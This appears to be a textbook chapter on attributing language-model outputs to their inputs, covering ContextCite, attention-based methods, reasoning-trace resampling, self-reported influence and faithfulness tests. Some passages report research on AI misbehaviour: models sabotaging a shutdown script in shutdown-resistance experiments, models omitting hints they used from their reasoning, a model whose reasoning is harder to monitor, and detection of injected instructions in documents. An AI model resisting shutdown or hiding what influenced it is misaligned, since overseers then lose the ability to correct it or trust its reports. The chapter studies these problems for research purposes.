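Contributive and corroborative methods give different results when a model misreads a passage. Suppose a company report says that profit fell from $12 million to $9 million, and a chatbot answers that profit rose to $12 million. The sentence about profit caused the answer, so a contributive method should give that sentence a high score. A corroborative method should return nothing, because nothing in the report supports the answer. The methods also differ when a prompt states that Paris is the capital of France. The sentence supports the answer "Paris", but the model would probably have given that answer without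 it, so its contributive score is close to zero.

Chatbot citations are usually meant to be corroborative. Developers train or prompt the model to produce them, and evaluators check whether the cited passage supports the claim. Evaluators can test contributive scores more directly, since deleting a sentence that caused an answer should make the answer less likely.

Researchers can also use the two kinds together. Cohen-Wang and colleagues showed a model only the sentences that had most influenced its answer and asked whether the answer followed from them. On 1,000 questions from each of two datasets, the model's replies separated its correct answers from its wrong ones substantially better than when it reread the whole context. An answer whose main causes do not support it, like the one about profit, is more likely to be wrong.

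### How ContextCite works

ContextCite fits a surrogate model to the effects of random deletions:

1. Split the documents in the prompt into sources, normally sentences.
2. Make a number of shortened prompts, keeping each sentence with a probability of 1/2.
3. Run the model on each shortened prompt and record the probability p of the original answer. The model does not write a new answer.
4. Convert each probability to a logit, ln(p / (1 − p)).
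5. Fit a linear surrogate with a lasso, which sets most coefficients to zero. The coefficients are the scores.

Converting probabilities to logits helps because a linear surrogate can predict numbers below 0 or above 1, which are valid logits but not valid probabilities. A rise in probability from 0.5 to 0.9 adds 2.2 to the logit, and a rise from 0.9 to 0.99 adds 2.4.

Apart from its use of logits, this method is close to LIME with equal weight on every altered input. The paper's main example is an answer about the weather in Antarctica, with a context of 98 sentences, for which ContextCite used 32 ablations. Two sentences were responsible for most of the answer. The effect of deleting both was nearly the sum of their separate effects, so a linear surrogate fitted well.

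Because most sentences are irrelevant to any one statement, the lasso can estimate 98 coefficients from 32 runs, which ordinary least squares cannot do. In theory, the number of runs needed grows in proportion to k × log(d), where d is the number of sentences and k is the number that matter. As with SPEX, a longer input therefore requires few extra runs, but a statement that draws on twice as many sentences requires about twice as many runs.

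### Tests and weaknesses

Cohen-Wang and colleagues used two measures. The top-k log-probability drop is how much the answer's log-probability falls when the k highest-scoring sentences are deleted. The linear datamodeling score covers the rest of the ranking. To compute it, they deleted random sets of sentences, added up the scores of the sentences that remained each time, and calculated the rank correlation between these totals and the answer's actual probabilities.

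The tests covered up to 1,000 examples from each of three datasets: questions about a Wikipedia article (TyDi QA), questions that require facts from several documents (HotpotQA), and summaries of news articles (CNN DailyMail). The models were Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini. With 32 ablations, ContextCite matched or beat all the alternatives:

- Leave-one-out finds the best single sentence to delete by definition, but the Wikipedia articles averaged 166 sentences, far more than 32 runs could cover.
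- Average attention, which adds up how much the model attended to each sentence, came close to ContextCite on Llama-3-8B but did poorly on Phi-3-mini.
- The size of the gradient with respect to each sentence's embeddings was less accurate.
- So was similarity in meaning between the sentence and the answer.

The datamodeling score somewhat favours ContextCite because it tests attribution scores on the same kind of random deletion that ContextCite learns from. The top-k drop does not have this problem.

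The method can also find instructions that an attacker has hidden in a document. It ranked the planted text first in 90 of 91 successful attacks on Llama-3-8B. On Phi-3-mini, it did so for 90% of 20 handwritten attacks and 85% of 22 attacks made by an optimisation program. In one apparent miss, Phi-3-mini refused to summarise an article about a town in New York, and ContextCite attributed the refusal to a sentence about a protester who set himself on fire. That sentence made the model refuse even without the attack.

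Repeated information is harder to handle, for the same reason that leave-one-out failed on the loan applicant at (1, 1). Suppose two sentences state the same fact, and the answer has a probability of 0.99 if either is present and 0.01 if both are missing. A quarter of the random prompts lack both, so the surrogate can learn that the sentences matter. Without the lasso's shrinkage, each gets a score of 4.6. But the surrogate wrongly predicts that deleting just one would make the answer less likely. If ten sentences state the fact, only one prompt in 1,024 lacks them all, and 32 ablations have about a 3% chance of including such a prompt. If they don't include one, all ten sentences appear irrelevant. Cohen-Wang and colleagues expect the linear surrogate to be inaccurate in such cases, and advise users to hold back a few ablations to check its predictions.

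Deleting text can also change the meaning of what remains. In their example, "John lives in Boston. Charlie lives in New York. He sometimes visits San Francisco", deleting the second sentence makes "he" refer to John instead of Charlie. They suspect that words depend on one another even more than sentences do, so a linear surrogate would be less faithful if each word were a separate source.

### Whether attention weights are explanations

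ContextCite takes about 32 times as much computation as generating the answer, although its runs can happen in parallel and the same runs serve for every statement in the answer. Attention weights would provide scores with much less computation, because the model already computes them while generating the answer. Before producing a token, a language model computes weights that determine how much information it takes from each earlier token. Each attention head, one of many units that do this in parallel, has its own set of weights, which add up to 1. Llama-3.1-8B has 1,024 heads. The weights look like a record of which parts of the text the model used.

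Jain and Wallace (2019) disputed this reading in *Attention is not Explanation*. They found that attention weights correlated poorly with other measures of importance, such as gradients, and that they could often change the weights a lot without changing the output much. Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) replied in *Attention is not not Explanation* that whether attention explains an output depends on what one requires of an explanation. A model may have used its original weights even if other weights would have led to the same output. They also found that a simpler model did poorly when it had to rely on the altered weights, which suggests that the original weights carried information the altered ones lacked.

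Part of the dispute was about the word "explanation". *On Behalf of the Stakeholders* (Calderon and Reichart, 2024) classes attention, gradients and LIME as feature attribution, and reserves "explanation" for findings that someone has selected and communicated to the people who need them. By that definition, neither a table of attention weights nor a table of Shapley values is an explanation.

Attention weights can fail to predict the effect of removing a token, because a weight is only one factor in what a head passes on. A token with a weight of 0.9 and a value of 0.01 contributes 0.009, while a token with a weight of 0.1 and a value of 5 contributes 0.5. In later layers, each position also contains information from other tokens, so attention to a position is not simply attention to the word there.

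Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, proposed finding out which heads to trust. Their method, AT2, gives each head h a coefficient θ_h and scores a source as

score = Σ_h θ_h × (attention that head h pays to the source)

It learns the coefficients from ablations, choosing those whose scores best predict how the probability of an answer changes. In one example, a model uses an article about an American football game to report the lengths of a kicker's field goals. One head attended strongly to the numbers 27, 21 and 25 in the article, which were the distances in the answer. Other heads attended to seemingly unrelated words, but a plain average gives all the heads the same weight.

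Training AT2 on 2,000 examples with 32 ablations each takes about 64,000 runs of the language model, as many as ContextCite would need for 2,000 explanations. After that, scoring a new answer takes less than half as long as a single run. Cohen-Wang and colleagues found that AT2 was about as accurate as fitting a new surrogate to each answer with many ablations, even on Phi-3.5-mini, where average attention did badly. Coefficients learned from a general set of instructions worked about as well as those learned from the task itself. Attention weights therefore contain usable information about influence, but ablations were needed to identify which weights contain it.

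### Propagating scores back through the model

LRP and other backward methods needed new rules to handle attention. *AttnLRP* (Achtibat and colleagues, 2024) supplied these, including one for softmax, the function that makes attention weights add up to 1. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (Jantsch, Koh and colleagues, 2026) treats softmax the same way in its method, LTP. LTP starts with the direction in the model's final layer that raises the score of the answer token. It passes this direction back through the layers, treating the non-linear steps as fixed multipliers with the values they had for this prompt, and then measures how far each input token points in the resulting direction. This takes one forward and one backward pass. The softmax rule keeps the calculation stable, but the scores no longer satisfy completeness.

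To compare methods, Jantsch and colleagues blanked out the highest-scoring tokens and recorded the probability of the correct next token, then did the same after blanking out everything else. Good scores should give a low figure in the first test and a high one in the second. The table shows the second figure minus the first, each summarised over different numbers of tokens, for Llama-3.1-8B:

| Method | Factual statements (Known 1000) | Questions about a passage (SQuAD) | Film reviews (IMDb) |
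|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 8.56 | 1.75 | 1.49 |
| Plain gradient | 10.80 | −3.27 | 0.06 |
| Integrated Gradients | 14.57 | 61.61 | 11.12 |
| Attention rollout | 2.46 | 28.85 | 7.14 |
| Mean attention | 19.21 | 72.40 | 11.53 |
| Last-layer attention | 19.57 | 60.08 | 11.89 |
| LTP | 28.09 | 74.78 | 30.17 |

LTP had the best total on all three datasets, by a wide margin on the film reviews and a narrow one on SQuAD. Mean attention beat Integrated Gradients on all three, which is evidence against rejecting attention weights entirely. But attention rollout, a more elaborate method that multiplies the weights across layers to follow information through the model, did worse than random scores on the factual statements. The comparison did not include ContextCite or AT2, so it does not show whether LTP improves on methods that learn from ablations.

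How attribution methods rank also depends on which sense of influence a test measures. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (Huang and Chan, 2026) introduced Grad-ELLM, which combines attention with gradients at each step of the answer. Grad-ELLM did well at finding words whose removal changed the output. No method was consistently best at finding words that could preserve the output on their own, much as Wang and colleagues had found for image classifiers.

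### Models behind an API

AT2 and LTP need access to the model's internals. ContextCite needs only the probability of a text that the user specifies, but many commercial services return only the text that the model writes. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (Rezaee, Safaei and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for this case. It collects prompts and responses from the model and trains a surrogate to tell matching sentences from mismatched ones. Some mismatches pair part of a prompt with part of a response to a different prompt. Others replace the model's response with one from a person or another model, so that the surrogate also learns what is typical of this model.

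A second network then learns to select a few prompt sentences so that the selected sentences fit a given sentence of the response and the remaining ones do not. Once trained, it works without further calls to the service. However, the surrogate learns mainly from which sentences occur together, and Rezaee and colleagues describe their approach as observational rather than causal. It could well select "Paris is the capital of France" as a source for the answer "Paris" even if the model would have given that answer without it, so its results may be closer to corroborative attribution. An optional training step reduces this risk by sending shortened prompts to the service and updating the surrogate with the new responses.

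### Sentences in a reasoning trace

Many recent models write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer, so tracing the answer means considering the model's own sentences as well as the user's. AT2 can score the model's sentences like any other source. Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested this on a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model, where AT2 again did about as well as surrogates fitted to each answer.

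When a sentence is deleted from a finished trace, later sentences may still repeat or build on it. In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) instead had the model write the rest of the trace again. They used a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek R1 and ten mathematics problems that it solved between 25% and 75% of the time. For each problem they took one correct and one incorrect trace. The 20 traces averaged 144 sentences.

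For each sentence, the procedure is as follows:

1. Cut the trace just before the sentence and let the model continue to a final answer 100 times.
2. Keep only the continuations that begin with a sentence of different meaning, as measured by a separate language model.
3. Cut the trace just after the original sentence and again let the model continue 100 times.
4. Compare the two sets of final answers, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence. This is 0 if the answers have the same distribution and grows as the distributions move apart.

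One of the problems asks how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The model initially worked towards 20, because there are five digits and each takes up to four binary digits. The correct answer is 19, because the leading 6 takes only three (110). Suppose the model then decides to check by converting the number to decimal. If 80% of the continuations with this decision give the answer 19 and the rest give 20, and the proportions are reversed without it, the decision gets a score of 0.83.

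An older method interrupts the trace after each sentence and forces the model to answer at once. In this example, it would attribute the answer to the conversion, because the model would be unlikely to say 19 before doing the arithmetic. Resampling attributes the answer to the decision, because the arithmetic almost always follows from it. Bogdan and colleagues found the same difference. Calculations had the largest effect on forced answers, while sentences that made a plan or expressed doubt had the largest effect under resampling. Both results can be right, because the answer may depend on the arithmetic even though an earlier sentence made that arithmetic nearly inevitable.

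Resampling measures a sentence's total effect, including its effect through what the model writes next. To isolate direct effects, Bogdan and colleagues blocked all attention to one sentence and recorded how the token probabilities in each later sentence changed. The results correlated positively with those from resampling in 19 of the 20 traces, but the average correlation was only 0.20, or 0.34 for sentences fewer than five apart. Bogdan and colleagues also identified "receiver" heads, which concentrate their attention on a few earlier sentences, often plans and expressions of doubt. The attention a sentence received from these heads correlated with its effect on later sentences at 0.22 on average. These correlations support the general pattern but are too low for one method to replace another on a particular sentence.

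Ten problems and one main model are a small basis for conclusions about reasoning in general. The method is also hard to scale, because resampling a single trace 100 times at each of its 144 sentences would take 14,400 continuations, many of them thousands of tokens long.

### Why an agent did what it did

An agent is a language model that can act, for example by running commands on a computer. Its commands are text, so in principle the same methods apply. But its context also contains its earlier commands and their results, so deleting an instruction afterwards can leave behind actions that make sense only because of that instruction. A simpler experiment is to edit the original prompt, rerun the agent from the start several times, and count how often it does the same thing.

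Rajamanoharan and Nanda did this in 2025 in Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*. Palisade Research, a non-profit organisation, had reported that some models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism, and many people wondered whether the models were trying to preserve themselves. In the Google DeepMind version, Gemini 2.5 Pro had to solve a series of maths problems and request each one with a command. Partway through, a message announced that the next request would shut down the machine, which would prevent the model from submitting its answers. The team counted the model as compliant only if it made that request immediately. Each figure comes from 1,000 runs:

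| Instructions | Compliance |
|---|---|
| Original task | 7% |
| With a warning that a shutdown message may appear and that the model must comply | 84% |
| With a statement that allowing shutdown takes priority over all other instructions | 100% |
| The same, and the model learns that it will be wiped and replaced | 100% |
| Original task, but the shutdown request comes after the answers are in | 100% |

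In the original version, failures to comply included harmless steps such as submitting the answers early. After the warning, they included attempts to rename the shutdown script or make it unusable. The instructions with a clear priority also eliminated resistance in OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, over 500 runs each.

Google DeepMind concluded that the resistance came from a conflict between two instructions with no stated order of priority. The last row of the table is good evidence for this, because the condition it reports removes the conflict without adding any instruction about priorities. The model's written reasoning also supports this, because whenever the model failed to comply after the warning, it mentioned a need to finish its task or save its progress.

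Scoring only the sentences in the original prompt could not have revealed this cause, because the cause was an omission from that prompt. Finding it requires using the edited prompt as the baseline. An edit can also change more than one thing at a time. The version that reached 100% also told the model to keep requesting problems, because the model had sometimes taken no action, treating that as the way to accept a shutdown. The experiment does not separate the effect of this clarification from that of the stated priority.

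The team did not claim to have ruled out a mild preference for survival, or that its wording would work in other settings. A commenter on the post argued that the model may still have recognised shutdown as an obstacle to its goal, and that explicit instructions merely outweighed this reasoning. One of the researchers agreed that the model might reason this way about its immediate task, but saw no evidence in this case of a general drive to survive. The edits show which instructions changed the behaviour, but they can't distinguish between these two accounts because both predict the same change.

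Palisade's later experiments make the exact wording look even more important. *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (2026) covers more than 100,000 trials with 13 models, including GPT-5 and Grok 4. Resistance varied with how strongly and clearly the prompt told the model to allow shutdown. Palisade's clarified prompts did not eliminate resistance, and when Google DeepMind tried them in its environment, they also worked less well than DeepMind's own. Models were also less likely to obey the instruction when it was in the system prompt, where developers normally put their standing rules, than when it was in the user's message.

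## Asking a language model which inputs it used

Experiments like the ones on shutdown take hundreds of runs for every version of the prompt. Asking the model which parts of the prompt its answer relied on takes much less computation. The reply, called a self-report, is in ordinary language, and any user can ask for one. But a model writes a self-report one token at a time, as it writes everything else. Nothing in that process guarantees that the report matches how the answer would change if the prompt were different, so a self-report can be wrong about what influenced the answer.

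We can test a model's claim about which inputs it used by ablating the prompt, which means removing the input it named and running the model again to see whether the answer changes. This catches inputs that the model named but did not use. To catch inputs that it used but did not name, we also have to remove other parts of the prompt. A model may answer the same prompt differently from one run to the next, so careful testers run the changed prompt several times. The test can check only claims about inputs, not a model's account of its method, such as how it added two numbers.

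### Hints that models used but did not mention

The earlier studies planted an input and checked whether the model's explanation mentioned it. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Turpin and colleagues (2023) gave models multiple-choice questions after a series of examples in which the correct answer always came first. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the models followed this pattern but generally gave other reasons when asked to explain their choices. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) adds that answers suggested by a supposed expert had the same effect. The explanations could look sensible because a model can usually find some argument for the option it has picked.

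Reasoning models write out their reasoning, but it can leave out inputs that influenced the answer. Chen, Benton and colleagues tested two of these models in 2025 by adding six kinds of hint to exam questions. According to Young, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned the hints that had influenced its answer only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1's did so 39% of the time.

Young then ran a similar test on 12 open-weight models with 498 questions. Each model answered every question once without a hint and once with each kind of hint, all pointing to the same wrong option. Young counted a hint as influential if the model switched to that option, which happened 10,276 times. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4, judged whether the reasoning acknowledged the hint. Acknowledgement rates ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, with no clear relation to a model's size.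 Models acknowledged 79.4% of the hints presented as coming from unauthorised access to the answer key, but only 35.5% of those presented as the model's own earlier answer.

DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% here, almost twice its earlier figure. Young attributes the gap to more explicit hints, possible updates to the model and a broader definition of acknowledgment. Scores also depend on the judge. The average over all 12 models was 69.7% with Claude Sonnet 4 as the judge and 82.6% with a combination of keyword rules and a panel of three other models. Percentages from different studies are therefore hard to compare.

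Many users never see the reasoning. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (Young, 2026) examined 10,506 cases in which models had followed a misleading hint. In 55.4% of cases, words related to the hint appeared in the reasoning but not in the answer, and in 11.8% they appeared in neither. Developers who can read the reasoning may not be able to rely on it either. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (September 2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's, because the newer model can better control what it writes in its reasoning and is less likely to include incriminating information.

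All these acknowledgment rates leave out hints that had no effect, so a model that mentioned every hint it received would score 100%, even though users couldn't tell which hints had affected its answers.

### Counting both kinds of error

Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026), in *Did the Model Use That?*, scored both kinds of error. They gave models a question together with a suggested answer, for example "I think the answer is X, but I'm really not sure." They also told the model to end with a line naming any information its answer depended on, or "none". To measure what the answer actually depended on, they ran the model four more times without the suggestion:

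- The suggestion is influential if the model gave the suggested answer, and gave it in at most one of the four reruns.
- It is non-influential if the model gave a different answer, or gave the suggested answer in at least three of the reruns.
- If the model gave the suggested answer and exactly two reruns matched it, they did not score the case.

An omission is a failure to credit an influential suggestion, and a false attribution is credit for a non-influential one.

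One question was how many houses there are in a game of Monopoly. The user suggested 32, which is correct, and the model answered 32. It also answered 32 in all four reruns without the suggestion. Its answer therefore did not depend on the suggestion, and the accurate report was "none". The model ended its reasoning by citing its own knowledge of the game, but in the final line it falsely credited the suggestion and added "I would not have given this answer without it".

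The opposite happened when a user wrongly suggested that Patrick Duffy played J.R. Ewing in "Dallas". The model agreed and reported that it had relied on nothing, but it answered Bobby Ewing in all four reruns. The difference matters to someone who asks a chatbot to check a belief, because the model's agreement is some evidence for the belief only if the model would have given the same answer without the user's suggestion.

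An input is influential in this sense roughly when it is necessary for the output. If a user's message and a retrieved document contain the same suggested answer, both may therefore count as non-influential, like the income and repayment record of the loan applicant at (1, 1).

### How eleven frontier models did

Zhou and colleagues tested eleven frontier models on 1,708 questions about trivia and common misconceptions, asking each question once with a correct suggestion and once with a wrong one. They scored the models by balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of influential suggestions that a model credits and the share of non-influential ones that it leaves uncredited. A model that credits every suggestion, credits none or guesses at random would score 0.50. GPT-5 mini credited 71% of influential suggestions and left 35% of non-influential ones uncredited, for a balanced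 accuracy of 0.53.

| Model | Credited when influential | Credited when non-influential | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 55% | 23% | 0.66 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 31% | 7% | 0.62 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 19% | 5% | 0.57 |
| GPT-5 nano | 20% | 9% | 0.56 |
| GPT-6.1-sol | 17% | 4% | 0.56 |
| GPT-5 | 16% | 3% | 0.56 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 11% | 3% | 0.54 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 10% | 2% | 0.54 |
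| GPT-5 mini | 71% | 65% | 0.53 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 8% | 1% | 0.53 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 1% | 0% | 0.50 |

Nine of the eleven models credited between 1% and 31% of the suggestions that had influenced them. The other two, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5 mini, credited more of them, but also credited many that had made no difference. The models rarely mentioned the influence anywhere else in the response.

These models rarely depended on a suggestion. Claude Opus 5.5 depended on one in 126 of about 3,400 responses, so a line that always read "none" would have been right about 96% of the time. The line it actually wrote added little to that. How often a model credits one kind of source also does not predict how often it credits another. Gemini 3.1 Pro credited only 8% of the user suggestions that influenced it, but it credited an answer key in the system prompt in 92% of the 40 cases where the key influenced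 it. GPT-5 never credited the key, although it had only eight such cases.

Models that take both images and text also tend to underrate how much their inputs affect their answers. *I Don't Miss You, but I Do* (2026) asked such models what they would answer if the image or the text were withheld, and then withheld it. In 52 of 64 comparisons, covering two models and four alternative wordings of the question, the answers changed more often than the models had predicted. The wording had a large effect on the predictions. On one dataset, removing a remark that repeating the same answer was normal raised the median predicted rate of change from 10.3% to 32.0%.

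### Training a model to report influence

Because reruns show which self-reports were wrong, they can also supply training data. Zhou and colleagues did this with a method called CREDIT:

1. The model answers a question that comes with outside information, and writes its attribution line.
2. Four reruns without the information show whether it was influential.
3. A program rewrites only the attribution line. It names the source if the information was influential, and otherwise reads "none".
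4. The model trains on its own responses with the corrected lines.

The outside information came from users, retrieved passages, search tools or another AI. The labels come from the model's own counterfactual answers, so nobody has to judge the examples by hand. The table shows the results for Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, when users made suggestions on 105 trivia questions that it had not trained on:

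| Version of Qwen3-8B | Omissions | False attributions | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 100% | 1% | 0.49 |
| Told to name only information that changed the answer | 96% | 3% | 0.51 |
| Trained to acknowledge influence in its reasoning | 100% | 0% | 0.50 |
| Trained on the same lines, shuffled at random | 78% | 22% | 0.50 |
| CREDIT | 14% | 14% | 0.86 |

Most surprisingly, the reasoning of the model in the third row distinguished influential from non-influential suggestions fairly well, with a balanced accuracy of 0.74, but none of this distinction appeared in the final answer. The result was the same when the attribution line played no part in the training.

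CREDIT also raised the scores of three other open models to between 0.85 and 0.90. On the questions used for the frontier models, Qwen3-8B rose from 0.53 to 0.79, higher than any of the eleven frontier models, which had not received this training. CREDIT made Qwen3-8B's dependence on suggestions visible, but the model still adopted wrong ones about as often as before.

Some of the improvement is easy to get without training. A rule that credits the suggestion whenever the answer matches it scores 0.76 to 0.89 on the three main models. With wrong suggestions, this rule does better than CREDIT, because a model would seldom give that particular wrong answer without the suggestion. Cases like Monopoly are hard because the suggestion is correct and the model may already know the answer. On the trivia questions with correct suggestions, the rule scored 0.58 for Qwen3-8B and CREDIT scored 0.83.

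The training transferred only partly to new sources of influence. Balanced accuracy rose from 0.51 to 0.75 for answers hidden in a question's metadata but barely changed for notes in the system prompt. A version trained only on user suggestions got worse at reporting the influence of search tools, falling from 0.72 to 0.53, because it had learned to name either the user or no source at all.

In *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026) trained models with rewards instead of corrected text. They inserted a word or a biased hint into a question and rewarded the model for mentioning the insertion only if it had changed the model's decision. For example, a model might conclude that Jordan stayed late to finish a colleague's report out of a wish to help, but switch to a wish for credit when the word "secretly" is added. A faithful explanation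 would then mention the secrecy. For biased hints, the correlation between a hint's influence on the decision and its mention in the explanation rose from near zero to 0.664 for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model.

Cheah and colleagues also trained models only to answer yes or no when asked whether an insertion had changed their decision. The models got better at this but still failed to mention the insertion in their explanations. As with CREDIT's comparison models, training to report an influence in one place did not carry over to another. The team measured influence before training and never updated the measurements, so the models' decisions may have drifted towards the old labels, which would account for part of the improvement.

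### Prediction or introspection

A model could learn to write accurate attribution lines without any access to its own workings. For instance, it might learn that models like it tend to follow suggestions on obscure questions, and credit the user whenever a question looks obscure. For responses that adopted the suggestion, Zhou and colleagues found that a classifier could predict influence with an AUC of 0.78 from just the question and the suggested answer. Adding the model's attribution line raised this to 0.87. The line therefore contained further information, but the model may have just been better than the classifier at judging which questions were hard for it. Zhou and colleagues claim that their method is accurate but do not claim that it involves introspection.

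*Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) proposes a stricter standard: a model that introspects should report on its own state better than another model does from the same information. The evidence that models meet this standard is mixed. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) trained models to predict how an answer would change if part of the prompt, such as a hint, were removed. They report that a model generally learned to explain itself better than other models did, even more capable ones. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that a model's own explanations helped predict its behaviour more than explanations from different models that had given the same answer. However, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes a study in which models were no better at estimating their own sampling temperature,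 which controls how random their output is, than that of other models.

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, re-examined experiments in which models had seemed to report on their internal states. In one experiment, models learned to predict labels that researchers had computed from those states. Simple classifiers given only the input predicted the labels just as well, so the models may not have needed access to the states. Singh and colleagues add that even real access would not be enough for introspection in the strong sense, which requires a model to represent its own states as well as use them.

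Someone who wants to know whether a chatbot's answer is independent needs an accurate report, whether it comes from introspection or from a learned prediction. The difference matters when an input comes from a source unlike those in the model's training, because a learned prediction can then be wrong without any sign of it, as happened with notes in the system prompt.

The main argument for self-reports is that they take less computation than reruns. CREDIT needs reruns only during training, and afterwards the model reports influence in the same pass as its answer. Checking one suggestion with four reruns takes four extra answers, and checking two takes eight. Reruns are also impossible for a user who has only the finished response, and they are hard to interpret when removing something, such as the system prompt, would change the task. But Zhou and colleagues estimate that even one rerun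 without the suggestion reproduces their four-run labels with a balanced accuracy of about 0.97, though this figure is optimistic because that rerun was one of the four. The trained self-reports reach only 0.86, so anyone who can remove the suggestion and ask again can get a better test with one more answer. Zhou and colleagues recommend such checks when the stakes are high. They also warn that the labels used to teach disclosure could teach a model to conceal an influence, in which case a rerun could still reveal it but the model's self-reports would not.

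## Testing whether the scores match the model's behaviour

A user can check a self-report by removing the input it names and running the model again. Scores can be tested in much the same way, because changing a feature with a high score should affect the output. But it is hard to decide how large the effect should be and which changes to the input make a fair test.

### Faithful and plausible explanations

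In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) call an explanation faithful if it accurately represents the reasoning behind a model's prediction, and plausible if people find it convincing. An explanation can be one without being the other. They think a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case. For example, a judge might see a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, with an explanation that sounds sensible but has nothing to do with how the model reached the prediction. Input scores are faithful if they match how the output responds to the inputs.

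Jacovi and Goldberg argue that human judgement should not be part of a test of faithfulness. People who rate a heatmap don't know what the model relied on, or they wouldn't need an explanation, so they can only judge whether the heatmap looks right. Comparing the heatmap with words that annotators marked as relevant has the same problem, because the model may have relied on other words, especially when its prediction is wrong.

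Explanations that improve users' decisions are not necessarily faithful either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Its users would do better because they would trust the nicer-looking explanations, even though the highlights had no connection with the model's reasoning. Studies with human users therefore measure usefulness rather than faithfulness.

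They also object to treating faithfulness as all or nothing. An explanation is simpler than the model, so someone who looks hard enough can nearly always find an input where the two disagree. It is more useful to ask how faithful a method is for a particular model, task or kind of input. The answer also depends on the test. Subhash and colleagues found that papers use the same names for different properties, so a claim of faithfulness means little unless the test is specified.

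### Checking the total

The quickest test is the completeness check that we used to see whether Integrated Gradients had taken enough steps. It needs only two runs of the model and catches numerical errors, but it can't detect whether the total is divided correctly among the inputs. For the loan applicant at (1, 1), with a baseline of (0, 0), the scores should add up to 1, so 1 and 0 would pass, and so would 5 and −4. Any method can also pass if someone rescales its scores to the right total.

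### Deleting and inserting features

To draw a deletion curve, we ablate the features one at a time, from highest score to lowest, and plot the output after each step. An insertion curve starts from the baseline and restores the features in the same order. If the ranking is good, the deletion curve falls early and the insertion curve rises early, so the area under the curve should be small for deletion and large for insertion.

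Suppose a third applicant to the lender has x = (0.4, 0.1) and a loan score of 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.6. With a baseline of (0, 0), the two possible rankings give these results:

| Ranked first | Deletion curve | Area | Insertion curve | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 0.6, 0.2, 0 | 0.25 | 0, 0.4, 0.6 | 0.35 |
| Repayment record | 0.6, 0.4, 0 | 0.35 | 0, 0.2, 0.6 | 0.25 |

Both tests give a better result when income is ranked first, which is right for her, because income adds 0.4 to her score and the repayment record adds 0.2. But the curves depend only on the order of the features' scores, so scores of 100 and 1 would give the same curves as 0.4 and 0.2. For the applicant at (1, 1), the deletion curve is 1, 1, 0 whichever feature is removed first, so we can't use it to choose between the Shapley values and Integrated Gradients.

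Comprehensiveness and sufficiency scores apply the same idea at a single cutoff, the k features with the highest scores. Comprehensiveness is how far the output falls when we remove those features, and should be high. Sufficiency is how far it falls when we keep only those features, and should be low. With k = 1, if income is the third applicant's top feature, her comprehensiveness score is 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4 and her sufficiency score is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. If her repayment record is the top feature instead, comprehensiveness is 0.2 and sufficiency is 0.4.

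For the applicant at (1, 1), sufficiency and comprehensiveness are both 0 for either feature. A score of 0 is the best possible result for sufficiency but a very poor one for comprehensiveness. Jacovi and Goldberg note that tests of this kind assume each feature contributes independently of the others, and the cap in the loan model breaks that assumption. The scores also depend on k, because removing more features usually lowers the output further.

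### Predicting the effect of random ablations

We can also ablate random sets of features and use the scores to predict each result. The predicted drop is the sum of the scores of the features we removed. ContextCite and SPEX both went through tests of this kind. For the applicant at (1, 1), there are only three ablations to try:

| Removed | Measured drop | Predicted by Shapley values | Predicted by Integrated Gradients |
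|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 0 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| Repayment record | 0 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| Both | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The correlation between predicted and measured drops is 1.00 for the Shapley values and 0.87 for Integrated Gradients. However, two of the three Shapley predictions are wrong by half a point. Correlation measures only how closely the points follow a straight line, not whether the predictions are the right size. The average error is one third of a point for both methods, so a test based on average error would rank them equally.

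No pair of scores could give three correct predictions, because each score would have to be 0 and the two would have to add up to 1. Some of the error therefore comes from giving each feature a single number, and a different attribution method would not remove it.

### Randomising the model's weights

Some methods produce attractive maps that hardly depend on the model. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) compared saliency maps with the output of an edge detector, a program that outlines the shapes in a photograph. The edge detector has no access to any classifier, yet its output looked strikingly similar to some of the maps. The paper's test replaces a network's learned weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output down, and recomputes the map at each stage. If the map stays the same, it can't depend on what the network learned.

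A linear model has weights of 1 and 2 and receives the input (10, 0.1). Replacing the weights with random values of −0.5 and 1.5 changes the gradient from (1, 2) to (−0.5, 1.5), and gradient × input from (10, 0.2) to (−5, 0.15). If we ignore the signs of gradient × input, the first feature dominates both times and little seems to have changed. With the signs included, we can see that the first feature has gone from raising the output to lowering it.

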